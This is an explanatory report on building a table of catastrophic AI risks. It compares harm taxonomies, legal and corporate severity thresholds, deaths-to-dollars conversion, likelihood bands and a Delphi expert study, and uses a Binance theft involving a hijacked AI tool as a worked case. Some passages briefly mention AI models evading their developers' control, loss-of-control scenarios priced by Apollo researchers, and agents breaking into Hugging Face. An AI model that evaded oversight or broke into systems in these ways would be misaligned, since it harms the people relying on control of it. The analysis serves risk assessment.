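- *Essential services*: disruption to transport, healthcare, education, finance, food, water, energy, emergency services, telecommunications and government services.
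- *Economic*: damage to the economy, including lost working hours.
- *Behavioural*: changes in how people behave, and public outrage.
- *Security*: effects on police, armed forces, borders and the criminal justice system.
- *International order*: damage to the UK's foreign relations and influence, violations of international law, and displacement of people.
- *Environmental*: damage to the environment.

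Departments score each dimension on the scope, scale and duration of the harm, and concentrate on damage inside the UK even when the event happens abroad. The focus on the UK makes a big difference to row A, because if the 10 million deaths were spread evenly over the world's population, fewer than 100,000 would be in the UK.

The four schemes divide up the same losses in different ways:

| Loss | RAND | CSET framework | Incident Tracker | UK register |
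|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Mortality | Physical health or safety | Physical harm | Human welfare |
| Injury and illness | Human capability | Physical health or safety | Physical harm; psychological harm | Human welfare |
| Money and property | Societal instability | Financial loss; property | Financial loss; property | Economic |
| Infrastructure and services | No separate category | Infrastructure | Infrastructure | Essential services |
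| Nature | Ecosystem instability | Environment | Environment | Environmental |
| Individual rights | Human capability, in part | Rights; bias; privacy | Rights; differential treatment; privacy | No separate category |
| Government and democracy | Societal instability | Democratic norms | Democratic norms | Security and behavioural, in part |
| Harmful content and false beliefs | No separate category | Harmful content | Toxic content; epistemic harm; child sexual exploitation and abuse | No separate category |
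| Foreign relations | No separate category | No separate category | No separate category | International order |

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) reports some consensus among AI taxonomies on the broad areas that AI can harm: people's physical and psychological well-being, their rights, political and economic structures, society and culture, and the environment. The UK register covers most of these but has no obvious place for individual rights. If faulty facial recognition led police to jail thousands of innocent people, the register might record the damage only as pressure on the courts or as public outrage. None of the four schemes gives animals or AI systems a category of their own.

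### Choosing the types

A list made for one purpose often has the wrong columns for another, so copying one of these lists into a new table may not work. It helps to check whether the types are distinct, observable and relevant to a decision.

Types are distinct if each loss fits only one of them. A fake video of an election official could count in the Tracker as toxic content, epistemic harm and harm to democratic norms. The video is the means of doing harm, and the false belief and the damaged election are the results. Overlapping types, like overlapping rows, inflate any total, but they matter little in a database that people only search. CSET kept discrimination separate from other rights violations, even though the two can coincide, because its researchers wanted to study discrimination by itself.

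A type of damage is observable if two people working separately would usually give the same answer. Hoffmann and Frase recommend using widely accepted definitions, stating where each category begins and ends, and trying the categories on representative cases before settling them. "Loss of trust" is not observable without a narrower definition. It is more observable if defined as a fall in the share of adults who tell an annual survey that officials count votes honestly. The survey misses some of what people mean by trust, but critics and supporters of a government can both check whether the share has dropped from 70% to 40%.

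Applying the observability criterion too strictly would remove every intangible harm from the table, even though how easy a harm is to see has little to do with how bad it is. It is better to keep the category, use the best available indicator and mark the entry as less certain.

A type of damage is relevant if a different entry for it would make someone act differently. Hoffmann and Frase describe a vehicle depot that uses AI to decide what to repair first. The depot might want to record delays as a separate harm, because a late repair can leave vehicles unavailable for a mission even when it costs little money. Relevance also depends on which threats share the table. A table that includes both AI and supervolcanoes needs a column for environmental damage. A table of everyday AI failures could probably do without one, since only one incident on the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Severity*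 page had a direct environmental damage score above negligible.

### Direct damage, knock-on damage and intermediate harms

A power cut does some damage directly and much more through the failure of services that depend on electricity. The UK Government expects a total failure of the electricity network to quickly cause failures in water and sewage, fuel distribution and communications. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 of row B's 5,000 deaths happen on the first day, from traffic accidents and failed medical equipment at home, and the other 4,700 happen over the following weeks, from dirty water, cold and lack of hospital care. A table that counted only direct deaths would include the 300 and leave out the 4,700.

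The choice is rarely this clear in practice. UK departments count deaths "directly attributable to the incident", and a reasonable assessor could include or exclude somebody who died because a hospital lost its water supply. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) notes that separating primary, secondary and tertiary effects is harder than it first looks.

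Willis and colleagues concentrate on direct effects, although they expect that a threat to civilisation would eventually cause damage in all four of their categories. They are much less confident about longer chains of events. They have high confidence that humanity can recover from a disaster that falls short of catastrophe, but medium confidence in their understanding of recovery from a catastrophe and low confidence in their understanding of how a catastrophe might lead to the collapse of civilisation. They use "low confidence" to mean that their understanding could easily change, not that the event is improbable.

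For some threats, most of the damage is knock-on damage. RAND's summary reports that a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly. For a supervolcano, it lists death as a secondary consequence, caused by damage to the environment. Analysts who applied the direct-only rule strictly would count perhaps a tenth of the possible deaths from nuclear war and could leave out most of those from a supervolcano. It is safer to put direct and knock-on damage in separate columns, with a time limit and a note of the steps that connect them. Readers who doubt those steps can then use only the direct-damage column.

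CSET uses "direct" differently, to describe the link between the AI system and the harm. Its framework counts a harm as AI harm only if it would not have happened had the system been absent or behaved differently. The death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018 meets this test, because the car's software struggled to recognise people crossing away from a crosswalk. A driverless train's crash into a wall in Delhi in 2017 does not, because staff had failed to set the brakes after maintenance. This rule is stricter than the one for row B of the invented table, which also includes attackers who used AI only to save time and would have succeeded without it.

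Giving infrastructure failure its own column can count the same loss twice, because infrastructure failure is mostly an intermediate harm. People mind a blackout because of the deaths, lost income and misery it causes, and the table already has columns for those final harms. Suppose $45 billion of row B's $50 billion loss is output that businesses can't produce without power. An analyst who adds an infrastructure column and prices the outage by its lost output counts that $45 billion again, for a false total of $95 billion.

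Intermediate harms are still worth recording. The UK government plans for consequences that many threats share, such as the loss of essential services, because a hospital's backup generator is useful whether hackers or a storm cut the power. Outages also show up within minutes, while it can take months to count the deaths they cause. An infrastructure column is useful to planners as long as nobody adds its figures to those in the other columns.

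Loss of trust in elections is an intermediate harm if it matters only because it leads to riots or to losing candidates refusing to leave office. In that case, the damage belongs in the columns for deaths and money. But if living under a government whose legitimacy half the country rejects is bad in itself, the loss of trust is a final harm and needs its own column. RAND includes governance failure among its consequence categories, which points towards treating it as a final harm.

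### Damage types for rows A, B and C

Applied to the invented table, the schemes give the following entries:

| Scheme | Row A: engineered pandemic | Row B: grid attack | Row C: loss of trust in elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths only | 10 million | 5,000 | None |
| RAND | Mortality; societal instability; reduced capability from lasting illness | Mortality; societal instability | Societal instability |
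| CSET framework | Physical health; financial loss | Infrastructure; physical health; financial loss | Democratic norms, if there is a clear link to an AI system |
| Incident Tracker | Physical and psychological harm; financial loss | Infrastructure; physical harm; financial loss | Democratic norms and epistemic harm, but only within single incidents |
| UK register | Human welfare; essential services; economic; behavioural; international order | Essential services; human welfare; economic; security | Behavioural, but outside the register of acute risks |

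Row A now lists several types of damage besides deaths, although none of them has a number yet.

Like a count of deaths, the Incident Tracker misses row C. It has two suitable categories, but it rates incidents one at a time. Its team acknowledges that the scale misses diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as the displacement of workers. If 2,000 fake videos about vote-counting appeared over five years, each with a small audience, every one could deserve a "negligible" rating even if together they caused trust in elections to collapse.

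CSET's framework names loss of trust as a possible intangible harm, but it requires a clear chain of events from an AI system's behaviour to someone harmed, so a gradual decline in trust with many causes would seldom qualify. The UK's 2026 register has a new entry for interference in democracy, which could cover a single campaign against one election. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) explains that the usual scoring of probability and impact works less well for systemic, enduring problems, so a slow decline would go to the separate analysis of chronic risks.

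RAND's scheme handles row C best. Willis and colleagues warn that AI could help people manipulate voters, divide populations and incite civil conflict, and name societal instability as the main danger. Their scale for governance failure has no defined levels, but the survey measure could be used to define them. Row C might then read "share of adults who trust the vote count falls from 70% to 40%, across one country, for at least ten years".

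## Set the threshold for "catastrophic" and compare unlike damage

In row B of the invented table, the AI-enabled attack on a power grid kills 5,000 people and costs $50 billion. Whether that is a catastrophe depends on the definition the analyst uses. California's lawmakers set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest that Saeri and colleagues compare with their own study, set it at 800 million deaths, 16 million times as many people.

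### Thresholds in current use

California enacted Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. The law requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report serious incidents to the state, and requires the largest of them to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in the AGORA archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model (one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations) will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

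The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

An earlier draft set a higher casualty threshold, more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, but its wording on incidents was broader. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, it covered damage from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". A hundred linked thefts of $20 million each would therefore have passed the $1 billion threshold together. Under the final law they probably don't, unless a court treats them all as one incident.

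Before its amendment, New York's RAISE Act used a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to a comparison published by Mondaq. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced that with California's figures, three kinds of model behaviour and single-incident rule. The governor signed it on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

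OpenAI sets a much higher threshold for economic damage. Its *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The definition does not mention single incidents. OpenAI says it chose a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also cover many smaller harms. When it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to show how it complies with the new laws, it described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach.

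Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, took the threshold for their taxonomy of loss of control over AI from a 2011 US government risk assessment. That assessment classed a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in economic losses, which they adjusted for inflation to about $1.4 billion. It used a threshold of only $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, so a threshold taken from it for row B, an attack on physical equipment, would be far lower.

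The UK Government's risk register has five impact levels, the highest of which is "catastrophic". The government's 2026 guide describes that level in words, as large numbers of casualties and fatalities and high economic costs. Its examples include a pandemic, a national power outage and a failure of the water supply.

| Threshold | People | Money | Money divided by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
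| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Roughly $100 million |
| Delphi study, "catastrophic" | More than 1 million killed | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Stix and colleagues, national-level event | No figure | About $1.4 billion | – |
| UK register, level 5 | Large numbers, in words | High costs, in words | – |

OpenAI's threshold is at least as high as the Delphi study's for financial loss and far lower for deaths. Row B's 5,000 deaths would meet OpenAI's definition of "severe harm", but its $50 billion loss would not. The word "severe" also means something different in the Delphi study, where it starts at a financial loss of $100 million.

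Some of the spread is reasonable because the thresholds serve different purposes. A developer whose model causes a catastrophe under California's definition has to report it within 15 days, and the penalty for not reporting is at most $1 million. A threshold that is too low creates some extra paperwork, but with one that is too high, the state might not hear about a disaster that killed several hundred people. A researcher asking which of 24 risks could damage a whole civilisation needs a higher threshold, because nearly every risk might pass one set at 50 casualties.

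Inflation also reduces the real value of a fixed dollar threshold. The $1 billion figure in the 2011 assessment had risen to $1.4 billion by the time Stix and colleagues used it, but California's law has no adjustment for inflation. The law requires a state department to review definitions including that of a frontier model every year, but not the damage threshold.

### The Delphi severity scale

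The experts in the Delphi study used a scale with five levels and ten kinds of harm. Five of the ten are enough to show how it works:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Infrastructure | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Brief local disruption at most | Slight irregularities at most | Contained leak of basic data at most |
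| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Up to a city-wide power cut | Election interference | Data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Several towns lose services | Systematic voter suppression | Data on up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Several cities without power | Authoritarian takeover | Data on more than 1 million people, or widespread surveillance |
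| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Several countries without power | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | Total surveillance state |

The other five cover property, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment and human rights. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among the five levels to show how likely each level was. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts were to use the highest level, according to the online version of the results from MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study.

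Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion have no level. Row B's $50 billion falls in this gap, and Saeri and colleagues use the same figure when they acknowledge the problem. "Catastrophic" originally started at $10 billion, but six experts who tested the survey while thinking aloud objected that this was too low. Estimates of yearly cybercrime damage were already above $10 billion, so a typical year of cybercrime would have counted as catastrophic. The team raised the floor of "catastrophic" to $100 billion but left the ceiling of "severe" at $10 billion.

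They decided against a sixth level because it would have made the survey harder to fill in without much gain in precision. That is a fair reason, but they could have closed the gap without another level by extending "severe" to $100 billion.

Row B's level depends on how the expert treats the gap. Its 5,000 deaths and a blackout across several cities are both level 4, so under the highest-level rule the whole threat is a 4 if the expert rounds $50 billion down and a 5 if the expert rounds it up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an expert believes some risk has a 15% chance of causing a loss in the gap and a 5% chance of causing a larger one. That expert could honestly report any chance of catastrophe from 5% to 20%.

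The levels also differ in width. Level 4 covers from about 100 deaths to a million, a factor of 10,000, while its financial range covers a factor of 100. An analyst can't use this scale to distinguish a disaster that kills 500 people from one that kills 500,000.

### Putting deaths and dollars on one scale

An analyst can check whether the columns match by converting deaths into money. Economists do this with the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. US agencies use values of about that size or somewhat higher.

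If each life is valued at $10 million, the study's threshold of 1 million deaths equals $10 trillion, which is 100 times its financial threshold of $100 billion. The mismatch remains at a much lower value. At $1 million per life, the deaths still equal ten times the financial threshold, and the two thresholds match only at $100,000 per life. With the original financial threshold of $10 billion, they would have matched at $10,000 per life.

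The method is less reliable when scaled up to a million deaths, because it relies on what people would pay to avoid a tiny personal risk, and nobody has asked them to price the loss of a large city. Such a loss would also destroy families, firms and public services that the survivors depend on. So $10 trillion is probably too low, and the mismatch is probably larger than a hundredfold.

California's two limits are much closer together. They match at $20 million per person, and the 100-person limit in the earlier draft would have matched at $10 million. OpenAI's imply something like $100 million, so its financial threshold is hard to reach compared with its threshold for deaths. (Both count serious injuries along with deaths, so the implied price of a death alone is higher still.)

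Because the Delphi scale's thresholds for financial loss and deaths are mismatched, a threat that mainly costs money can reach level 5 far more easily than one that mainly kills. A 10% chance of "catastrophe" could mean a 10% chance of losing $100 billion or of several million deaths. Saeri and colleagues concede that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, and may have imagined different routes to the same level.

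They also warn that the levels might not be equivalent. For example, they suggest that authoritarian lock-in, meaning a dictatorship that nobody can remove, might be closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. At $10 million per death, a loss of $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths. That loss and lock-in are each enough for a 5, even though lock-in is equivalent to perhaps ten thousand times as many deaths.

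The lower levels have similar oddities. A leak of identifiable data on 2 million people is level 4, the same as row B's 5,000 deaths, although companies lose data on that scale fairly often. Because the score is the highest level in any column, the column with the loosest definition tends to determine it.

Saeri and colleagues think it would take a separate Delphi study to agree on which levels of different kinds of damage are equally bad. Someone building a smaller table could start by setting the threshold in one column, then ask how much damage in each other column would be equally bad. At $10 million per death, a threshold of 1 million deaths corresponds to $10 trillion in financial losses, and a threshold of $100 billion corresponds to 10,000 deaths.

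Conversion also lets an analyst add different kinds of damage together, which thresholds that use "or" do not. An incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would fall below both of California's limits, but at $10 million per life the total damage is $1.3 billion. Row B is more awkward because its total of $100 billion exactly equals the Delphi study's financial floor. Its deaths come to $50 billion and its financial loss is another $50 billion, so neither reaches the floor alone.

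Stix and colleagues went furthest with money and used economic impact as a stand-in for everything. From 130 works they collected 40 scenarios of losing control of AI, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to price. The most expensive came to $550 trillion, and they placed each scenario on a scale that runs up to that figure:

severity = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

Their $1.4 billion threshold scores 62, and row B's $50 billion scores about 73. Human extinction is at the top of the scale, at $550 trillion, or about $69,000 for each of 8 billion people. This method therefore puts an even lower price on a life than the Delphi scale does.

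They intended to plot two qualities, severity and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm from continuing). But persistence was hard to price separately, so they used the same estimate of economic impact for both, and the second axis adds no information. They acknowledge that economic impact may not be the perfect proxy and suggest measuring health or well-being instead. They also left out the gradual disempowerment of humans because its outcome was too uncertain to price.

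### The highest score or the average

An analyst who doesn't want to convert all damage into money still needs a way to combine several scores into one. The UK has changed how it does this. In the UK Government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 3* (2015), overall impact was the mean of five scores from 0 to 5, for deaths, illness or injury, social disruption, economic harm and psychological impact. By 2023 there were seven dimensions, and the government's methodology specified only that assessors "combined" the scores. The 2026 guide describes impact as "driven by the most severe consequences" across the seven, which is close to a highest-score rule but leaves some room for the other scores to count.

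The change can reverse the order of two threats:

| Threat | Scores on seven dimensions | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 1.6 |
| Y | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Z | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |

X is the least serious of the three by mean score but the most serious by highest score. Under the 2015 rule, a disaster scored 5 overall only if it scored 5 on every dimension, so one that killed an enormous number of people but left the economy untouched could look moderate.

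The better rule depends partly on how much damage each step on the scale represents. The 2023 methodology describes the UK's impact scale as logarithmic, so each level represents a multiple of the damage at the level below. Suppose that the multiple is ten and that a given level is equally bad on every dimension. If a score of 1 is one unit of damage, a 3 is 100 units and a 5 is 10,000. X then does 10,006 units of damage and Y does 700, so X is about 14 times worse. The mean wrongly ranks Y as worse because it averages the levels rather than the damage they represent.

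For a general multiple *k*, X does more total damage than Y when:

k⁴ + 6 > 7k²

This holds for any *k* above √6 (about 2.4), so on most logarithmic scales the highest score is a better guide than the mean to which of these two is worse.

The highest-score rule can still rank threats wrongly. If each step multiplies damage by five, X does 631 units of damage and Z does 875, but the rule ranks X above Z. X does more damage only if each step multiplies damage by about seven or more. The rule also gives X the same rank as a threat that scores 5 on all seven dimensions. Planners would probably want to tell those two apart, because a disaster that overwhelms hospitals, courts and the power supply together is much harder to manage than one that overwhelms hospitals alone.

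Adding a kind of harm to the table also affects scores differently under the two rules. If a threat does no harm of that kind, its mean score falls, so an analyst can make a pandemic look milder by including damage to foreign relations and wildlife. Under the highest-score rule, the threat's score can only rise or stay the same, so a table with ten kinds of harm, such as the one in the Delphi study, gives each threat ten chances to be rated catastrophic.

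A change in the 2026 register illustrates the newer rule. The UK Government raised the failure of water infrastructure to level 5 after further analysis found much worse effects on essential services than expected. Under a seven-way mean, a rise of one level on a single dimension would have added only 0.14 to the overall score. Showing all seven scores beside the overall score takes only a little extra space and lets readers see what caused such a change.

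### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, "FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft", November 2026). Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool (Futurism, November 2026).

| Threshold | Is $6.3 billion enough? | Other conditions |
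|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, six times over | A frontier model must have materially contributed through one of the listed behaviours |
| New York | Yes, six times over | The same, and the law was not yet in force |
| Stix and colleagues | Yes, more than four times over | Humans must have lost control of an AI system |
| Delphi study | No, level 4 | None |
| OpenAI | No, about 3% of $200 billion | None |
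| UK register | The guide gives no figure | Damage inside the UK counts most |

The theft easily passes California's financial test. Stolen cryptocurrency counts because the law covers intangible property, but a fall in the value of the owners' shares would not count. The theft was also probably a single incident, despite the long preparation.

The conditions about the model's behaviour are much harder to meet. Nobody has suggested that the theft involved a weapon of mass destruction. Theft by an AI model counts only if no human meaningfully oversaw it, and hackers who steer a hijacked tool towards the money are overseeing it, although lawmakers had a different kind of oversight in mind. The theft could still count if the tool evaded its user's control. Binance did lose control of the tool, but "evading" suggests something the model does itself, and here people took it over. So the theft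 is probably not a catastrophe under California's law, even though it cost more than six times the limit. A different account of how independently the tool acted could change that.

The law's threshold is best read as two tests, one for the size of the loss and one for how it happened. A risk table that uses only the $1 billion figure will include many events as catastrophic that the law excludes.

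### All the damage, or only what AI added

Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in the November 2026 Jerusalem Post article "Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says" that Binance's own hijacked AI tool was the only new element in the theft. The hackers' other steps needed no AI. If he is right, entering all $6.3 billion as damage from AI may be misleading.

One expert in the Delphi study raised the same problem, writing that the survey did not make clear whether harm meant an absolute amount or a comparison with a world without AI. The expert's example was a statistical formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate it in certain groups of patients, who are then less likely to get a transplant, and perhaps dozens to hundreds die each year as a result. But the alternative might be an expensive blood test that these patients' insurance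 would not cover. The formula might therefore save some lives compared with no test, even though it leads to more deaths than a perfect test would.

For an event that has already happened, the damage that AI added is the actual loss minus the loss to expect without AI:

added damage = L₁ − p₀ × L₀

Here L₁ is the actual loss, p₀ is the chance that the attackers would have succeeded without AI, and L₀ is the amount they would have taken if they had succeeded that way. Suppose the hackers had a 60% chance of stealing the same amount without the tool. AI then added $6.3 billion − 0.6 × $6.3 billion, or about $2.5 billion. If they could have stolen only $2 billion by other means, with the same chance of success, the added damage rises to $5.1 billion.

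Nobody knows p₀, the hackers' chance of succeeding without the tool, but we can work out how much it matters. If the haul would have been the same, AI added more than $1 billion as long as p₀ was below about 84%. Someone who thinks the other preparations made success nearly certain should put AI's contribution below California's $1 billion figure, and almost anyone else should put it above.

The law doesn't require this subtraction. The whole loss seems to count towards the threshold if a model materially contributed to it, and none of it counts otherwise. CSET's rule is also all-or-nothing, because it accepts a harm as AI harm only if it would not have happened without the system's involvement. Such tests are easier to apply than an estimate of p₀, but they could count $6.3 billion for one theft and nothing for a very similar one.

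The same expert asked whether the profits some companies make when an AI system performs unequally cancel out other people's losses. Theft is an extreme case, since the thieves have what the victims lost. An economist adding up everyone's wealth might count most of the $6.3 billion as a transfer. A government that regards North Korea as a threat would not count the country's gain as a benefit, and might consider the theft worse than an accidental loss of the same size. A table should therefore state whose losses it counts and whether it subtracts anyone's gains.

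Total damage is the right figure for people who have to deal with the consequences, because customers who lost their savings need the same help whether or not AI played a part. The damage added by AI is more useful for decisions about AI, such as whether an exchange should give an AI tool access to its accounts, because removing the tool would prevent only that part. A table can have a column for each, with a range for the added damage where the evidence is thin. For Binance, the total would be $6.3 billion, and the damage added by AI would be between zero and $6.3 billion until somebody establishes what the hackers could have done without the tool.

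## Estimate likelihood, or explain why you cannot

The 8% in row B and the 0.3% in row A are invented. Anyone filling in a real table needs a source for such numbers or has to leave the cells empty, and the three main examples handle this differently. The UK Government picks one bad scenario for each threat and puts it in a band of probabilities. Saeri and colleagues asked experts how likely each level of damage was. Willis and colleagues, at RAND, decided not to make probabilities central.

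### The UK's likelihood bands

In the UK register, likelihood means the chance that the reasonable worst-case scenario happens at least once within a fixed period. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) matches its five scores with the "yardstick" of probability words that UK intelligence analysts use:

| Score | Chance within the period | Words on the yardstick |
|---|---|---|
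| 5 | Over 25% | From "unlikely" (25–35%) to "almost certain" (95–100%) |
| 4 | 5–25% | "Highly unlikely" |
| 3 | 1–5% | "Remote chance" |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | "Remote chance" |
| 1 | Under 0.2% | "Remote chance" |

The top likelihood score starts at only 25% because nearly everything in the register is unlikely. Departments use data, models and expert judgement to estimate the percentage for accidents and natural hazards. For attacks, they weigh the attackers' intent and capability against the target's vulnerability, then convert the result to a percentage so that both kinds of risk fit on one chart.

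Bands are useful because officials can often defend a rough figure when they can't defend an exact one. Each band is about five times as high as the one below, so 2% and 4% fall in the same band and an official doesn't have to choose between them. The UK government also rates its confidence in each score, based on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions and outside events that could change the score. Each risk has its own chart, where lines extending from the dot show how far the score could move.

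Scoring a single scenario gives planners the definite case they need, but that scenario is only one point on the curve that Kaplan and Garrick called the risk. Suppose two threats each have a 2% chance of killing at least 1,000 people, and one of them also has a 0.5% chance of killing a million. If officials choose a scenario with 1,000 deaths as the reasonable worst case for both, the two threats get the same scores.

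The published method sets no threshold for how improbable a version of a threat must be before officials exclude it as extreme. This matters a great deal in a table of catastrophes, because the excluded versions may be the ones the table is meant to record. An official could reasonably leave out row A, an engineered pandemic with 10 million deaths, as an extreme version of a biological attack.

The government also groups some sensitive risks and plots the average of their scores. If a group contained four independent attack scenarios, each with a 3% chance, its dot would be in the 1–5% band, but the chance of at least one of them happening would be 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11.5%, which falls in the next band up.

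### Two years or five

The UK's two-year period for malicious threats gives them lower scores than the five-year period it uses for other risks. If the danger stays constant, a five-year probability P₅ converts to a two-year one like this:

P₂ = 1 − (1 − P₅)^(2/5)

Row A drops from score 2 to score 1 when its 0.3% becomes about 0.12%, and row B drops a band when its 8% becomes 3.3%, although neither threat has become less dangerous.

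The different periods also affect comparisons between attacks and accidents. Suppose hackers and faulty equipment each have a 1.5% chance per year of causing a national blackout. The faulty equipment has a 7.3% chance over five years and scores 4, while the hackers have a 3.0% chance over two years and score 3. The shorter period will lower scores fairly often, because it divides small probabilities by about 2.5 and each band spans a factor of five. If threats were spread evenly across the middle bands on a logarithmic scale, about 57% of them would drop by one score.

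The split has a sensible basis, since attacks change quickly and officials can assess other risks with confidence over five years. For AI-enabled attacks, though, a two-year figure can miss a large rise in risk in later years. Suppose the rate of AI-enabled grid attacks doubles every year, with the same 3.3% probability over the first two years. The five-year probability is then about 29%, enough for the top score, instead of the 8% that a constant rate would give. A table could show both periods and note whether the analyst expects the rate to rise.

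The split also depends on accidents changing slowly, and accidents involving AI probably don't. No human attacker directed the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so a similar event might count as non-malicious and be given the five-year period, even though the models involved can change within months.

### Attackers who adapt

The likelihood of an attack is harder to estimate than that of a flood because attackers can switch to a softer target, which is called threat shifting. Suppose there is a 40% chance that somebody makes one serious attempt on either the power grid or the water supply. An attack would succeed 20% of the time on the grid and 15% of the time on the water supply. An attacker who knows this picks the grid, so the chance of a successful attack is 40% × 20%, or 8%.

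Engineers then halve the attacker's success rate against the grid to 10%. If the attacker doesn't react, the chance of a successful attack falls to 4%. If the attacker switches to the water supply, the chance falls only to 0.4 × 15%, or 6%. The defence then helps by two percentage points instead of four, and the remaining danger moves to another row. Estimating each row separately would miss this.

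Adaptation also weakens the evidence from past attacks. Five years without an attack on the grid might mean that nobody can attack it, or that attackers had easier targets which have since improved their defences. A good estimate can also look wrong afterwards if it was high and officials responded by fixing the weakness, which prevented the attack.

An older version of the UK's method partly avoided the problem by including attacks without a numerical likelihood. According to a document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), to be included, a risk generally needed either evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in the next year, or credible evidence that attackers had the intent and capability and that the UK was vulnerable. This rule determines which threats are included but doesn't help much with comparing them.

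### What people mean by "unlikely"

Many tables give likelihood in words, which is often no safer than giving a number because sources describe the same probability differently. On the intelligence yardstick, 5–25% is "highly unlikely". The UK Government's 2026 guide calls the same band "High" for a future pandemic, and BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), an article from a professional body for business continuity, repeats that the pandemic's likelihood is high. The Record, a cyber security news site, described attacks in the same band as "unlikely" and called this fortunate.

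All of these are defensible. "High" is a pandemic's likelihood relative to the other risks in the register, while "highly unlikely" is its position on a scale that runs up to certainty. But a hospital manager may well order more protective equipment after reading "high" and not after reading "highly unlikely".

In 1951 the CIA analyst Sherman Kent's office wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent meant a probability of about 65%, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on that wording, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Defining such terms for readers only partly solves the problem. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested sentences from the UN climate panel's reports. They found that people read "very likely" and "very unlikely" as much closer to 50% than the panel's definitions, even with those definitions in front of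 them.

Verbal likelihood terms are also too coarse for catastrophes. "Remote chance" covers the three lowest UK likelihood scores, so an analyst who reports only that phrase could mean 1 in 25 or 1 in 10,000. Putting the number beside the phrase takes almost no effort.

### One hundred points from each expert

Saeri and colleagues asked experts directly for numbers in a Delphi study covering the five years to September 2030, with rounds in September, October and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and each rated only those of the 24 risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among levels of harm. One expert, for example, gave unfair discrimination 70 points for "substantial" harm, 30 for "severe" and none for "catastrophic", the top level. The reported likelihood of catastrophe is the average number of points given to "catastrophic".

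After the first round, the experts saw charts of one another's answers and anonymous comments, and could revise their answers. The anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to a famous colleague, and the comments let someone who has misread a definition notice the mistake. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Spreading points also lets an expert report that a risk will probably do moderate damage but might do an enormous amount, which a single scenario would not show.

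These are the results for the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
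| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | Between 5% and 10% |

The intervals come from bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the experts' answers and recalculating the average each time. They show how much the average might change with a different set of similar experts, but not how far the experts might be from the truth. If everyone made the same mistake, the interval could be very narrow even though the average was wrong. The count of 18 risks at or above 10% is also slightly uncertain, because the interval for false information extends below 10%.

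An average can also hide disagreement. If four-fifths of the experts gave dangerous capabilities 5% and the rest gave it 87.5%, the average would be 21.5%, a figure none of them gave. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts differed most over how many points to put on catastrophe. Some thought the danger from AI systems pursuing their own goals was implausible with current designs, while others thought it was unlikely but could become catastrophic very quickly. A table that gave the median and the spread beside the average would show such a split.

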